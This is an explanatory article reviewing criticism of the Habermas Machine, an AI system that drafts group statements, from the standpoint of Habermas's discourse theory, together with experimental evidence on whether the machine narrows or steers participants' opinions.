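# Criticism of the Habermas Machine from Deliberative Democracy and Habermas's Discourse Theory

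## What the Habermas Machine does and what Habermas meant by deliberation

The Habermas Machine is an artificial intelligence system that turns the written opinions of a small group of people into a single statement for the group to endorse. Researchers at Google DeepMind described it in the journal *Science* in October 2024. They named it after Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), the German philosopher whose work did much to shape the theory of deliberative democracy, and they offer it as an aid to democratic deliberation. Critics argue that its users do not deliberate in the sense that theory requires. Palomo Hernández argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation* that the design confines people to producing and rating opinions in private and gives them a secondary role in their own discussion.

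Deliberative democracy is the view that collective decisions are legitimate when they rest on public reasoning among free and equal citizens. Millions of people cannot reason together in one room, so practitioners convene minipublics, small groups of citizens, usually chosen by lot, who deliberate on a public question. Citizens' assemblies are one kind, and France, Canada and Iceland have used them on questions of national policy. These assemblies are expensive and slow, and some members talk more than others. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues set out to remedy these shortcomings with a machine.

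Platforms for large-scale consultation, such as Polis and Remesh, existed before the Habermas Machine. Participants submit short statements and vote on one another's, and the software maps where opinions cluster. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* points out that such tools can do little with the content of what people write. A language model can work from whole paragraphs, including the reasons people give for their views.

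### The procedure

Tessler and colleagues recruited adults living in the United Kingdom and put them in groups of about five. In roughly an hour, each group considered three questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16 or to privatise the National Health Service. For each question, every participant had five minutes to write an opinion in private. The opinions averaged 65 words, and most people gave both a position and a justification.

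The opinions go to a system of two language models. The generative model, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla, writes 16 candidate group statements. The team trained it on statements that earlier participants rated highly. A much smaller reward model then uses what each person has written to predict how that person would rank the 16 statements.

The reward model learned to do this from rankings that earlier participants had made. The team broke each ranking into pairs (this statement over that one) and fitted a Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise choices into scores. If r(s) is the score of statement s for a given person, the probability that the person prefers s to another statement t is

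e^r(s) / (e^r(s) + e^r(t)).

If two candidate statements have equal scores, the person has a predicted 50% chance of preferring either one. A one-point lead raises the chance for the higher-scoring statement to about 73%. Sorting the statements by score gives the person's predicted ranking.

A simulated election then takes the predicted rankings as ballots, counts them by the Schulze method, and returns one winner. The system repeats the whole process to give people several statements to choose from. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) put the number of statements at four in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*. With 16 candidates in each election, the system produces 64 drafts, and participants see four of them.

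The participants then rate how far they agree with each statement and how well argued it is, and rank the statements. The Schulze method picks a winner from their real rankings. Each participant privately writes a critique of the winner. The generative model receives the critiques, the original opinions and the winning statement, and the system produces a revised set of statements by the same process. The group ranks these too, and each person then says whether they prefer the revised winner or the initial one. There is one revision, and a round lasts about 15 minutes. The participants know throughout that an algorithm wrote the statements.

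Tessler and colleagues describe this as caucus mediation, a term from dispute resolution. A caucus mediator talks to each party privately and then proposes something they might all accept. The parties do not address one another. In the Habermas Machine's standard procedure, participants learn what the others think only through the group statement. The designers acknowledge that people who never meet cannot read one another's faces or build relationships. The system also does not check facts, keep people to the topic or moderate what they write, and the designers say that any real use should be part of a larger process that selects participants carefully.

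### How the vote picks a statement

An invented example shows what the Schulze method does. Five people have written about lowering the voting age to 16. To keep it short, suppose there are three candidate statements instead of 16. Statement A favours the change, B opposes it, and C proposes to try it in local elections first. The reward model predicts these rankings:

| Number of people | First | Second | Third |
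|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | C | B |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 1 | C | A | B |

If only first choices counted, A and B would tie with two votes each and C would come last. The Schulze method compares the statements in pairs. Against A, C has the support of the two people who put B first and the one who put C first, so it wins by 3 to 2. Against B it wins by 3 to 2 as well, this time with the two people who put A first. C beats every rival head to head and becomes the group statement, although it is the first choice of only one person. It is also nobody's last choice. (Sometimes no statement beats all the others, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The method then compares chains of victories and judges each chain by its weakest link.)

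In this sense the method picks the most widely acceptable text. The designers also valued the method's independence of clones. A language model asked for 16 statements may well write several that are nearly the same, and a simple count of first choices would split their supporters' votes among them. The Schulze method prevents this, though strictly only for statements that every voter treats alike.

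The "most widely acceptable" statement can still be one that a minority strongly opposes. If three of the five people had put A first, A would have won however strongly the other two objected. Chooi and colleagues therefore call the method "inherently majoritarian" and doubt that it suits a search for common ground. The designers did find that minority opinions influenced the winning statements, but Chooi and colleagues reply that this is an average over many groups and doesn't protect the minority in any particular group. They would prefer a rule that gives every minority a veto in proportion to its size. Under such a rule, two people out of five, or 40% of the group, could block a statement if they both ranked the same set of more than 60% of the candidates above it, which means at least ten candidates out of 16.

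A participant can endorse a group statement without believing it. The designers take their sense of "common ground" from the philosophy of language, where it means what the members of a group accept for the purposes of discussion, even if some do not personally believe it. A participant may rank a statement highly because it fairly records where the group still disagrees.

### Communicative and strategic action

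The critics take their standard from Habermas, and most of their vocabulary comes from *The Theory of Communicative Action*, his two-volume 1981 work of social theory. He divides social action by what a person is trying to achieve. In strategic action, people try to get others to do or accept something, and convincing them matters only if it helps. In communicative action, people try to reach an understanding, and they make their plans depend on whether the others accept what they say. The words may be the same in both cases. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* explains, a person can act strategically by letting listeners believe, wrongly, that mutual understanding is the aim.

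Communicative action works through claims that a listener can challenge. On Habermas's account, a speaker makes three such claims with every serious utterance: that what she says is true, that it is right by the norms that apply, and that she is sincere. Suppose a woman at a public meeting says, "Sixteen-year-olds pay tax, so they should have the vote." A listener can question the fact by asking how many of them pay tax. He can accept the fact but question the norm, since plenty of people who pay no tax vote. Or he can question her sincerity if he suspects she only wants votes for her party. She has implicitly guaranteed that she can back her words with reasons, and he is free to answer yes or no. They have reached an understanding if he says yes because her reasons persuade him, but not if he says yes because she is his employer.

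Philosophers have contested much of this. Habermas held that strategic uses of language depend on communicative ones. A lie, for example, works only among people who normally take each other at their word. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most commentators think he failed to prove this dependence. Others object that he treats strategic actors as lone egoists, although people can pursue success together and for unselfish ends. In *Reason and Communication*, Fuchs (2026) thinks Habermas defines communication too narrowly. Habermas would class an anonymous death threat as strategic action, but Fuchs sees no reason to deny that it communicates something. These disputes weaken the case against the Habermas Machine only to a limited extent, because that case doesn't depend on Habermas's larger thesis about language. It requires only a difference between convincing people and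 obtaining their assent, which several of Habermas's critics accept.

### The conditions of argument and the discourse principle

Most claims in daily life go unchallenged, but when someone disputes one, the people involved can stop and argue about it. Habermas reserves the word "discourse" for this activity. He adapted its rules from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy. Anyone able to speak and act may take part, question or introduce any assertion, and express attitudes, desires and needs. No coercion, from inside or outside the discussion, may keep people from using these rights. Participants must say only what they believe and, when asked, justify it or explain why they will not. The rules are meant to leave the "unforced force of the better argument" as the only force at work.

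No real meeting fully satisfies these conditions, but Habermas holds that people who argue in earnest unavoidably presuppose them. Someone who said, "We convinced everybody by throwing out those who disagreed," would contradict herself, because excluding people does not count as convincing them.

Habermas develops a test for norms from this account of argument. In *Between Facts and Norms*, his 1992 book on law and democracy, he calls it the "discourse principle", which holds that a norm of action is valid only if "all possibly affected persons could agree as participants in rational discourse". The principle concerns whether people *could* agree under the right conditions. Their actual approval is not enough, since they may be misinformed or afraid.

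The principle reworks Immanuel Kant's demand that people act only on rules they could will for everyone. A person can apply Kant's test alone, by imagining herself in everyone else's place. Habermas (1998) thought that this works only where people's lives and interests are much alike. In a varied society, he thought, each person has to test the norm from their own understanding of the world, and this takes real communication. But no conversation can include everyone a norm affects (some are not yet born), so he had to allow participants to argue on behalf of those who are absent. Some critics think this exception undermines his objection to Kant's test, because a few people who imagine everyone else's views are doing much the same thing as Kant's solitary reasoner.

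### The public sphere

Habermas's theory of democracy relies partly on the public sphere, because he did not expect a whole nation to hold a discourse under ideal rules. He introduced the idea in 1962 in a history of the coffee houses, salons and journals where private individuals began to discuss and criticise what governments did in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Nearly all of these people were educated men of property, as he later acknowledged. The term now covers the open network of communication in which citizens form opinions and criticise those in power.

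*Between Facts and Norms* connects this network to the state. Citizens argue in the press, in associations and in everyday conversation, without any fixed procedure. When the system works, the opinions they form reach parliament, where representatives debate them again under formal rules and turn some of them into law. Habermas calls what citizens generate in this way "communicative power". Officials have administrative power, the ability to get things done by command. In his view, their use of it is legitimate only if it answers to the public's communicative power. In *Communicative Power in Habermas's Theory of Democracy*, Flynn finds an ambiguity in how Habermas uses the term and considers it serious, because communicative power is the theory's main counterweight to money and administration.

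In *Reflections and Hypotheses on a Further Structural Transformation*, Habermas (2022) traces the legitimacy of democratic decisions to two requirements. Everyone affected must be able to take part as an equal (inclusion), and the decision must depend on a prior exchange of reasons for and against (deliberation). A vote without deliberation would only count whatever people happened to think, while the considered judgement of a few would leave out others who are affected. He thought that only state institutions, above all parliaments, meet both requirements, even approximately. The public sphere, which makes no binding decisions, has the more limited task of supplying the competing opinions from which voters and legislators choose.

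In the same article, Habermas addresses what he saw as a common misunderstanding about agreement. People who argue about politics do aim at agreement, since each believes their view is correct and wants the others to see that it is, but this makes them quarrel all the more. "To argue is to contradict," he writes. He values discussion for the freedom to say no, because people who never meet with criticism cannot correct their mistakes. He judges deliberation in the public sphere by the quality of the contributions, not by consensus, which he considers unattainable there anyway. Citizens need to agree only on the basic principles of their constitution, which give an outvoted minority a reason to accept the result for the time being.

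Tessler and colleagues, who designed the Habermas Machine, explain its name in a single sentence, citing the first volume of *The Theory of Communicative Action*. According to them, Habermas proposed that when rational people deliberate under idealised conditions, "agreement will emerge in the ...". Their critics dispute this reading of Habermas.

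## Arguments from theory: can people deliberate without answering one another?

Some of the criticism would stand even if the designers had read Habermas correctly, because it concerns the fact that users of the Habermas Machine never address one another. In *Computation and Deliberation* (BLOG@CACM, 2024), Henrik Skaug Sætra, a researcher in the philosophy and ethics of technology, asks readers to imagine people isolated in pods who develop policy by interacting only with the machine. Sætra accepts the statistical findings in the *Science* paper but thinks "deliberation" is the wrong word for what the participants did.

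### No exchange of reasons

Sætra's main argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People deliberate only if they give one another reasons and respond to the reasons they receive.
2. Users of the Habermas Machine give their reasons to the machine, and only the machine responds.
3. Therefore, they do not deliberate.

Palomo Hernández supports the second premise by pointing out that participants act only four times, always alone, and never have to defend an opinion against anyone else. He compares this to the division of labour in a factory, where the owner splits a job into small tasks to make each one cheaper. In his view, the Habermas Machine automates the demanding parts of a discussion and leaves people the routine ones, when automation could have done the reverse.

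Sætra also objects that people lose something valuable when they stop meeting. He describes deliberation as a social process that builds trust and empathy, and in which quarrels and emotional reactions help people understand the values behind a position. For example, a father who opposes letting 16-year-olds vote might admit, when pressed, that he is really worried about what teachers tell his children. He may never mention that worry in a written opinion of 65 words. Sætra faults the experiments for not measuring whether participants came to respect the people they disagreed with.

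Several of the machine's designers replied in an August 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They grant that trust, empathy and reciprocity are largely absent from their procedure, but argue that people who fear disapproval may be more candid in private, where they can write to a machine without being judged or having their names attached to what they write. They consider it an empirical question whether a group needs trust and empathy to produce a good proposal. They expect the answer to depend on the purpose, since people trying to end a conflict may need trust more than people trying to agree on a document. They also concede that a policy everyone supports in principle may fail in practice if people do not trust one another. However, they argue that only participants enjoy the benefits of meeting, while a public decision may affect far more people, and a digital process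 could include more of them.

The designers have only a little evidence on this question. In surveys after the experiments, participants frequently said they had learned about other viewpoints, and most of the time they felt they had influenced the outcome. These answers partly address Sætra's concern about understanding, but they are self-reports and do not show whether participants came to respect one another more. The essay also cites a study of Stanford University's online platform for deliberative polls, in which a representative sample of citizens discusses an issue and organisers survey their views before and after. Participants rated discussions with an automated moderator as highly as discussions with a human one. But they were talking to one another by video, and the moderator mainly managed the conversation. The study is therefore better evidence that software can assist direct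 discussion than that people can deliberate without it.

Sætra suggests that physical presence might be needed for the full benefits of deliberation. Habermas's theory does not require it, since he counted arguments in the press between people who will never meet as part of the public sphere. His theory does require that people can challenge a claim and that someone is responsible for defending it. The Habermas Machine partly meets this requirement through participants' written justifications and critiques. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), which proposes a framework for assessing how democratic AI decision processes are, says the rounds of critique push participants past their first reactions towards underlying reasons. It describes participants' work on a shared statement as indirect collaboration, but also calls the process "a very controlled form of deliberation".

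But suppose the group statement repeats the woman's point that sixteen-year-olds should vote because they pay tax, and another participant objects in his critique that few of them earn enough to pay any. The model may remove the claim, soften it or leave it alone. She never sees the objection, so she cannot answer it or learn from it, and he never finds out whether she had a good answer. The Habermas Machine responds to criticism by revising its text, but a revision neither defends a claim nor admits that it was wrong. Monti, who assesses chatbots by the standards of discourse ethics (Habermas's account of moral argument), describes them as linguistic machines that perform communication without being communicative agents. They influence what people decide to do, but not in the reciprocal way that two speakers influence each other.

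If deliberation requires people to answer one another's reasons, the argument therefore succeeds against the standard procedure, but it does not rule out private mediation as one stage of a larger process. The machine's designers name alternatives to strict caucus mediation as a subject for future research. Sætra points out that many theorists now judge deliberation across a whole political system rather than event by event. By that standard, a component such as the secret ballot can be useful without being deliberative. Palomo Hernández doubts that the machine would meet this standard well, because the procedure has no place for the organisations that connect a small group of citizens with the general public.

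Some later work would reduce direct participation further. *Habermolt* (2026) argues that the main limit on the use of mediation systems is the reading and writing they still require of people, and proposes having AI representatives deliberate for them.

### Preferences as given

Palomo Hernández also argues that the Habermas Machine treats the formation of preferences as something that happens outside deliberation. Deliberative democracy, he says, must give people room to reflect on what their preferences should be, and they do this by arguing in public. The Habermas Machine takes people's existing preferences as given, predicts how well each draft would satisfy them and selects the draft that satisfies them best. He calls this logic utilitarian because it looks for the greatest total satisfaction.

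His evidence for the utilitarian label comes from a predecessor that Bakker and colleagues at DeepMind presented in 2022, in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. That system predicted how strongly each person would agree with each draft and combined the predictions with a "social welfare function". If r₁(s), …, rₙ(s) are the predicted levels of agreement of n people with statement s, the utilitarian function is their average:

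(r₁(s) + … + rₙ(s)) / n

The system returns the statement with the highest average. The team also tried a "Rawlsian" function, named after the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by how they treat the worst off. Under this function, a statement's score is that of the most dissatisfied person, min(r₁(s), …, rₙ(s)), and the system returns the statement with the highest score.

The 2024 system converts each person's predicted scores into a ranking and counts the rankings by the Schulze method. The difference can be large. In this invented example, five people's predicted agreement with three statements runs from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

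| Statement | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4.0 | 1 |
| Y | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 4.8 | 2 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4 |

The utilitarian rule picks Y, which has the highest average. The Rawlsian rule picks Z, because nobody is below 4. The Schulze method picks X, which three of the five people prefer to each of the others.

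In their 2025 essay, the designers give two reasons to be wary of welfare functions. These functions rest on the questionable assumption that one person's strength of feeling can be measured against another's, and they may reward people who exaggerate. If the first three people convinced the system that they rated X at 7 and Y at 1, X's average would rise to 4.6 and Y's would fall to 2.4, so X would win under the utilitarian rule as well. Exaggerating this way does not affect a ranking, because a first place counts the same however strongly the person feels.

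The word "utilitarian" fits the 2022 predecessor better than the Habermas Machine. But the change to a ranked vote does not answer Palomo Hernández's main objection, because such a vote also combines preferences without considering the reasons for them. A better answer is that participants also criticise a statement that draws on other people's opinions, and some change their position during a session. Palomo Hernández allows that people may reflect by themselves. In his view, however, their positions change because the machine presents them with a potential agreement that it predicts they will accept, not because they argue with peers.

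The Habermas Machine draws on participants' written reasons in its drafts, so one person's reason may still persuade another. But readers of a draft cannot tell who gave a reason, how many people shared it or whether the model added it. People can form preferences under these conditions, but they have less to go on than in an open discussion, where they can ask.

### Agreement as the goal

The criticism that most directly concerns Habermas comes from *AI system named "Habermas Machine"* (2024), a post on a blog about Habermas and Rawls. The post denies that he ever made the claim about agreement that the designers attribute to him, either in the book they cite or elsewhere. According to the post, he thought that conflicts of interest or value must often end in a fair compromise or a majority vote, and that some have no solution acceptable to everyone.

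The post quotes a passage from the cited book that comes closer to the designers' claim. In it, Habermas says that people arguing over whether a statement is true, whether a moral norm is right or what an expression means must suppose that they could in principle reach a rationally motivated agreement, "if only the argumentation could be conducted openly enough and continued long enough". The designers are therefore right that he connected agreement with ideal conditions, but they mistook an assumption people make when they argue for a prediction about the public sphere, where he did not expect consensus.

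Palomo Hernández argues that the same mistake shaped the machine:

1. On Habermas's theory, people who argue must be open to agreement, but they need not reach it, and any conclusion they do reach remains open to challenge.
2. The Habermas Machine has succeeded only when it has produced an agreement, which it treats as final.
3. The machine therefore demands as a result what Habermas required only as an attitude.

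The attitude matters because it separates communicative from strategic action. But Palomo Hernández does not think that deliberation has failed when two people who are open to persuasion argue and remain unconvinced. Even without agreement, deliberation can improve the quality of public argument and make a later decision more legitimate. The Habermas Machine, he says, cannot end with the discovery that people's positions are irreconcilable. He also worries that people will see its final statement as something rational and objective that has "emerged", when it should remain a political choice that they can reverse.

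Tessler and colleagues anticipated part of this in the *Science* paper by allowing a group statement to record disagreement. The 2025 essay suggests the wording "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y." Such a statement can set the agenda for a later discussion, negotiation or vote. Participants may also accept an outcome as legitimate because the process was fair, even if they disagree with it. The designers describe the machine's statements as proposals for people to criticise, revise or reject, and say the machine is not meant to make binding policy.

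These replies weaken the second premise. The procedure always returns a statement, since the vote picks a winner even when all five people dislike every option. But participants also rate how far they agree with each statement, so a winner that nobody supports will have low ratings. If the organisers publish the ratings along with the statement, readers can see that the group did not agree; otherwise, they may mistake the least unpopular text for the group's opinion. The software also does not prevent people from reopening the question afterwards. The experiments stopped after one revision, but the essay allows for more. Palomo Hernández acknowledges that he studied the published design, not its use in practice, and that many of his criticisms also apply to other organised forms of deliberation.

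In their replies, however, the designers describe what such a system could do. They trained the tested version for the narrower aim of writing statements that participants would endorse. The essay's example of its output is a statement of shared values that begins "We believe". A draft that sets out a disagreement wins only if people rank it above drafts that play the disagreement down.

### The kind of agreement

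Even a statement that everyone endorses may not be an agreement in Habermas's sense. Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, uses discourse theory to examine the machine and raises three issues: the nature of the agreement, moral inclusivity and the machine's implicit rationality. He believes that AI can benefit deliberation and means his remarks to be constructive. His larger concern is the future of practical autonomy, roughly people's capacity to decide for themselves how to act. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026), Volpe holds that optimising for consensus may conflict with "communicative autonomy", which people lack if they cannot contest how a text represents them.

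In *Between Facts and Norms*, Habermas distinguishes a consensus, in which the same reasons convince everyone, from a compromise, which each party may accept for different reasons. Suppose that two people both rank first a proposal to try votes at 16 in local elections. One sees it as a step towards a lower voting age everywhere, and the other sees it as a harmless way to delay that change. Their written opinions might reveal this difference, but their identical rankings do not. Wide endorsement of a statement therefore does not always mean that people share a conviction. This is no reason to reject the result, since Habermas accepted fair compromises as a legitimate part of politics.

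Inclusivity matters because the discourse principle refers to everyone whom a norm may affect. In their 2025 essay, the designers cite Habermas's ideal that "no one capable of making a relevant contribution has been excluded", and they hope to approach this ideal by eventually extending AI mediation to very large groups. But the reward model resembles the solitary reasoner that Habermas objected to in Kant, because it evaluates most of the drafts on the participants' behalf. Participants do vote on the remaining drafts, a real check that the solitary reasoner lacked, but they cannot bring back a draft that the model eliminated by wrongly predicting they would dislike it. The designers concede that such errors may be more common for people who are from underrepresented groups, write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views. They suggest letting participants see and correct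 the predictions.

Volpe's third issue, the rationality implicit in the machine, can be put as a question about why a statement wins. In communicative action, people's acceptance counts because reasons have produced it. The Habermas Machine searches for acceptance directly. Both models were trained partly on participants' judgements of how well argued a statement was, but the votes rank statements by agreement. A draft may therefore win because its reasons are better or because its wording is vaguer. The designers found the statements informative in small groups, but warn that in large groups, optimising for endorsement might lead to "short, bland statements that say little of substance".

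Zaghouani proposes a partial remedy in which software would trace each clause of a group statement to the contributions behind it. Participants could make up to three challenges per round to clauses that misrepresent them, or more if their views are poorly represented. The design still needs testing. It would let people contest how the machine interprets their words, which is the autonomy Zaghouani finds in Volpe's argument, but they would still need another way to question one another's reasons.

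### Insincere participants

The designers concede in their 2025 essay that the system assumes people are sincere. A participant who would be content with a trial in local elections might write that sixteen-year-olds must never vote, hoping to pull the group statement towards no change. The designers also warn that people who use the machine repeatedly may learn to manipulate it, and ask whether users would still take part in good faith if the political stakes were real.

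Habermas would class such a misstatement as concealed strategic action, because it works only if the others believe it is sincere. People exaggerate in meetings too, and the *Science* paper lists strategic extremism among the faults of open debate. But others in a meeting can challenge a speaker's sincerity, perhaps by pointing out that he said the opposite last week. In caucus mediation, only the machine reads the original opinion, which lets nervous participants speak honestly but also shields dishonest ones from such challenges.

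The designers call for research on ways to detect insincere opinions, encourage truthful ones or adjust the voting rule to account for strategic behaviour. Automatic detection might make the results more accurate, but software would then judge whether a person is sincere. On Habermas's account, the people being spoken to should make that judgement.

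## Evidence from the experiments: does the mediator narrow or steer opinion?

When people cannot question one another, the machine's text is the main thing that can change their minds. Critics fear that it may narrow opinion by drawing everyone in a group towards one position, or steer people's views through its wording or selection without their noticing or agreeing to it. Tessler and colleagues gathered evidence on both concerns in experiments with 5,734 UK residents. They registered their sample sizes and main analyses in advance, which left them less room to pick favourable results.

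### Machine and human mediators

To compare the machine with human mediators, the team recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to be the mediator. The mediators were not professionals, but they received training in writing group statements and could earn a generous bonus for each statement the group preferred. The other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. This experiment had no critique stage, so it compared first drafts only.

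The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and length affected the ratings. Participants still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the team adjusted for length. A separate panel of 155 raters found them clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view, but saw no difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

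The machine therefore writes more acceptable first drafts than a briefly trained amateur. This is little evidence of whether it narrows or steers opinion, since a group might prefer a text for the smoothness that worries the critics.

### Convergence within groups

Tessler and colleagues measured division by asking participants, before and after the session, whether they agreed with a position such as "Taxes are too high". A group's agreement score is the gap between the percentage who agree and the percentage who disagree. A group of five that splits 3–2 scores 20, one that splits 4–1 scores 60, and a unanimous group scores 100.

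In the three main cohorts (1,692 people), the average score rose by 6 to 9 points. If one person changed sides in one of every five groups and nobody else changed position, the average would rise by 8 points. In the first cohort, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

In 30% of rounds, participants said their view had moved closer to the group's, and in 60% they said it had not changed. Yet in two-thirds of rounds they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion as best expressing what they now thought. Perhaps many saw the statement as a fuller version of what they already believed. It may also have been broad enough to fit several different beliefs.

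Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions instead of group statements, and their agreement scores did not rise. Mediation therefore does more than show people what others think. But these participants could not reply to one another and wrote no critiques, so the experiment does not show how the machine compares with a conversation, the comparison that matters most to its critics.

Convergence alone also cannot show why people changed their positions. Suppose a group splits 3–2 on lowering the voting age to 16 before the session and 4–1 afterwards. The woman who changed sides may have found a good argument in the group statement. She may have worked out from it which side was winning and joined that side so as not to be left out. Or the wording may have been so accommodating that she ticked "somewhat agree" without changing her mind. The agreement score rises by 40 points in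 all three cases, but Habermas would count only the first as an understanding reached through reasons.

The team tested whether repeatedly seeing statements that favour the majority pressures people into agreeing. If it does, groups that saw more of these statements should have moved further towards the majority, but the team found no such relationship (b = 0.058, P = 0.37). However, participants may be able to tell from a single statement which side most of the group is on, so they could still have conformed. Asking them to explain their new positions, or surveying them again some weeks later, would help show whether they had.

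In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence in the rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the machine's. They suggest that caucus mediation itself may bring people together, whoever mediates. This weakens the idea that the machine has a special power to homogenise opinion, but the concern remains because a machine could put far more people through the same process than human mediators could.

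### What happens to minorities

About 77% of rounds in the main cohorts began with a disagreement. The majority grew in 29 to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26%. If everyone were equally likely to change sides, majorities would tend to shrink, because they have more members to lose, so the difference suggests that minority members were more likely to switch.

To find out how much weight the statements gave each side, the team used a sentence encoder, a program that turns a text into a list of 768 numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each question they encoded a plain "yes" statement (y) and a plain "no" statement (n), and located every other text t along the line between them. On a scale where "no" is 0 and "yes" is 1, the position of t is

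(t − n) · (y − n) / |y − n|².

The team then looked for the mixture of minority and majority opinions that best matched each group statement's position. Minorities made up 29% of a group on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first drafts, matching their share of the group, and 0.36 in the revised statements. If the majority's opinions averaged 0.8 on this scale and the minority's averaged 0.2 in a hypothetical group, a weight of 0.29 would put the statement at about 0.63, and a weight of 0.36 would put it at about 0.58.

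These figures are good evidence that the machine does not simply ignore dissent. They show less about whether it preserves the dissenters' reasons. A statement could reach 0.58 by reporting the minority's best argument, or by leaving that argument out and stating the majority's view more mildly.

Giving each person equal weight may also be the wrong standard. Spang and Coeckelbergh, in *A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes*, a response posted by *Science*, raise the issue of how much each person stands to gain or lose. In a group of five discussing rents, two tenants would receive about two-fifths of the weight, even if the other three owned their homes and had little at stake.

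### Larger groups

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the designers propose aggregating opinions in tiers to avoid bland statements in much larger groups. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, and finally one for all ten clusters. Each of the 111 statements would draw on only ten texts, so people could check it against its sources.

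The designers say the idea needs testing. One weakness is that the outcome may depend on who sits together, much as an election result can depend on how district lines are drawn. Suppose the 1,000 residents sit at tables of ten, and 100 of them share an unusual concern. If they are spread evenly, each table has one of them, and if the table statements omit the concern, it cannot return at a later stage. If the same 100 people sit together, they fill ten tables and can write a whole cluster's statement.

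*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found a related problem in summaries of large consultations. Researchers collected 3,000 opinions from people in the United States on ten questions and had 18 language models summarise them. Another 4,500 people wrote their own opinion and judged how well a summary represented it, and the researchers trained a small model to imitate these judgements. By this model's scores, the summaries consistently under-represented minority positions, and the order in which a model received the opinions affected the result. The scoring model agreed only moderately with people (a correlation of about 0.48). The summarising models also had no reward model, vote or critique stage, so the study shows what language models tend to do without the Habermas Machine's safeguards.

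Other designs use AI to widen a discussion. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) describes a bot that follows a group chat, identifies arguments nobody has made and introduces one with the words "Have you considered". In two preregistered experiments with 1,786 and 2,611 people, the bot increased the range of arguments, even when participants knew it was an AI. *Beyond Moderation*, a study from Stanford University, tested a procedure closer to the Habermas Machine's, in which people vote on AI-written consensus statements between rounds of real discussion. Participants had more nuanced conversations and liked them better, and the effects were strongest for those who began with the most extreme views. How much a mediator narrows opinion thus depends partly on what it is designed to do, and mediation need not replace direct discussion.

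### Movement across groups and the test for slant

Evidence relevant to steering comes from a virtual citizens' assembly that Tessler and colleagues held over three weeks in 2023. The 200 participants were demographically representative of the UK. They heard no expert testimony, and every small group discussed the same nine questions through the machine. On five questions, opinion tended to move in the same direction across groups:

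| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% |

Opinion on Brexit did not change. Opposition to universal free childcare rose from 33% to 41%, but the shift in ratings was not statistically significant. The evidence is also weaker for the last three rows of the table than for the first two.

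A shift from 39% to 51% turns a minority position into a majority one, so its cause matters. People who consider a question carefully may tend towards the same answer, or the machine may have pushed every group the same way. The changes do not all favour one political side, which is some evidence against a general partisan slant. But every group in the assembly used the machine, so there is no unmediated group for comparison.

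The team tested for slant on the scale from "no" to "yes". For each group and question, they calculated the share of the machine's statements that fell on the "agree" side of the group's median opinion, then checked whether a higher share predicted more movement towards agreement. The estimated effect was positive but not statistically significant (b = 0.11, P = 0.152), and they concluded that bias in the language model had not driven the changes in opinion.

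That conclusion is stronger than the result supports. The standard error was 0.07, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.25. The data are compatible with no effect and with an effect twice as large as the estimate.

The test also misses anything that does not affect a statement's position between "yes" and "no". For example, two statements might both support slightly easier asylum rules, but one opens with families fleeing a war and the other with employers who cannot find workers. Both could have the same score and still move readers differently. A statement that left out the strain on local housing could also have that score. The encoder's 768 numbers may capture some of these differences, but the test uses only the position along the line between "yes" and "no".

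Another problem is that the test compares groups with one another. If the machine framed asylum in the same way for everyone, it might move every group in the same direction, and comparing the groups would not detect this. The test therefore rules out only a fairly obvious kind of steering, though these problems do not show that the machine steered the assembly.

The designers identify the reward model as another possible source of bias, writing in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that it is difficult to ensure that its errors do not "systematically bias outputs in subtle ways". *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the machine infers how much each person would like each statement, whereas some other tools ask people directly. When the team removed parts of the system one at a time, they found that the simulated election,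 which relies on these inferences, contributed most to participants' endorsement.

### Steering in a later experiment

The clearest evidence that an AI facilitator can change a group's decision comes from *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026). All five authors work at Google DeepMind, so the study is not independent of the company, though its results do not reflect well on such tools. In the larger of two experiments, 675 people in groups of three discussed by text chat how to divide a budget among charities. The researchers donated $7,200 across both experiments, and groups that agreed more closely had more influence on where the money went.

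Each group held three five-minute discussions in random order. One had no facilitator. In another, a language model summarised what people had said. In the remaining one, the model looked for problems such as premature agreement and stepped in with questions.

Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement. There was little room for improvement, since groups typically scored about 91 out of 100 by the end of their first discussion. But the facilitators changed the allocation of the budget. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less with the questioning facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one.

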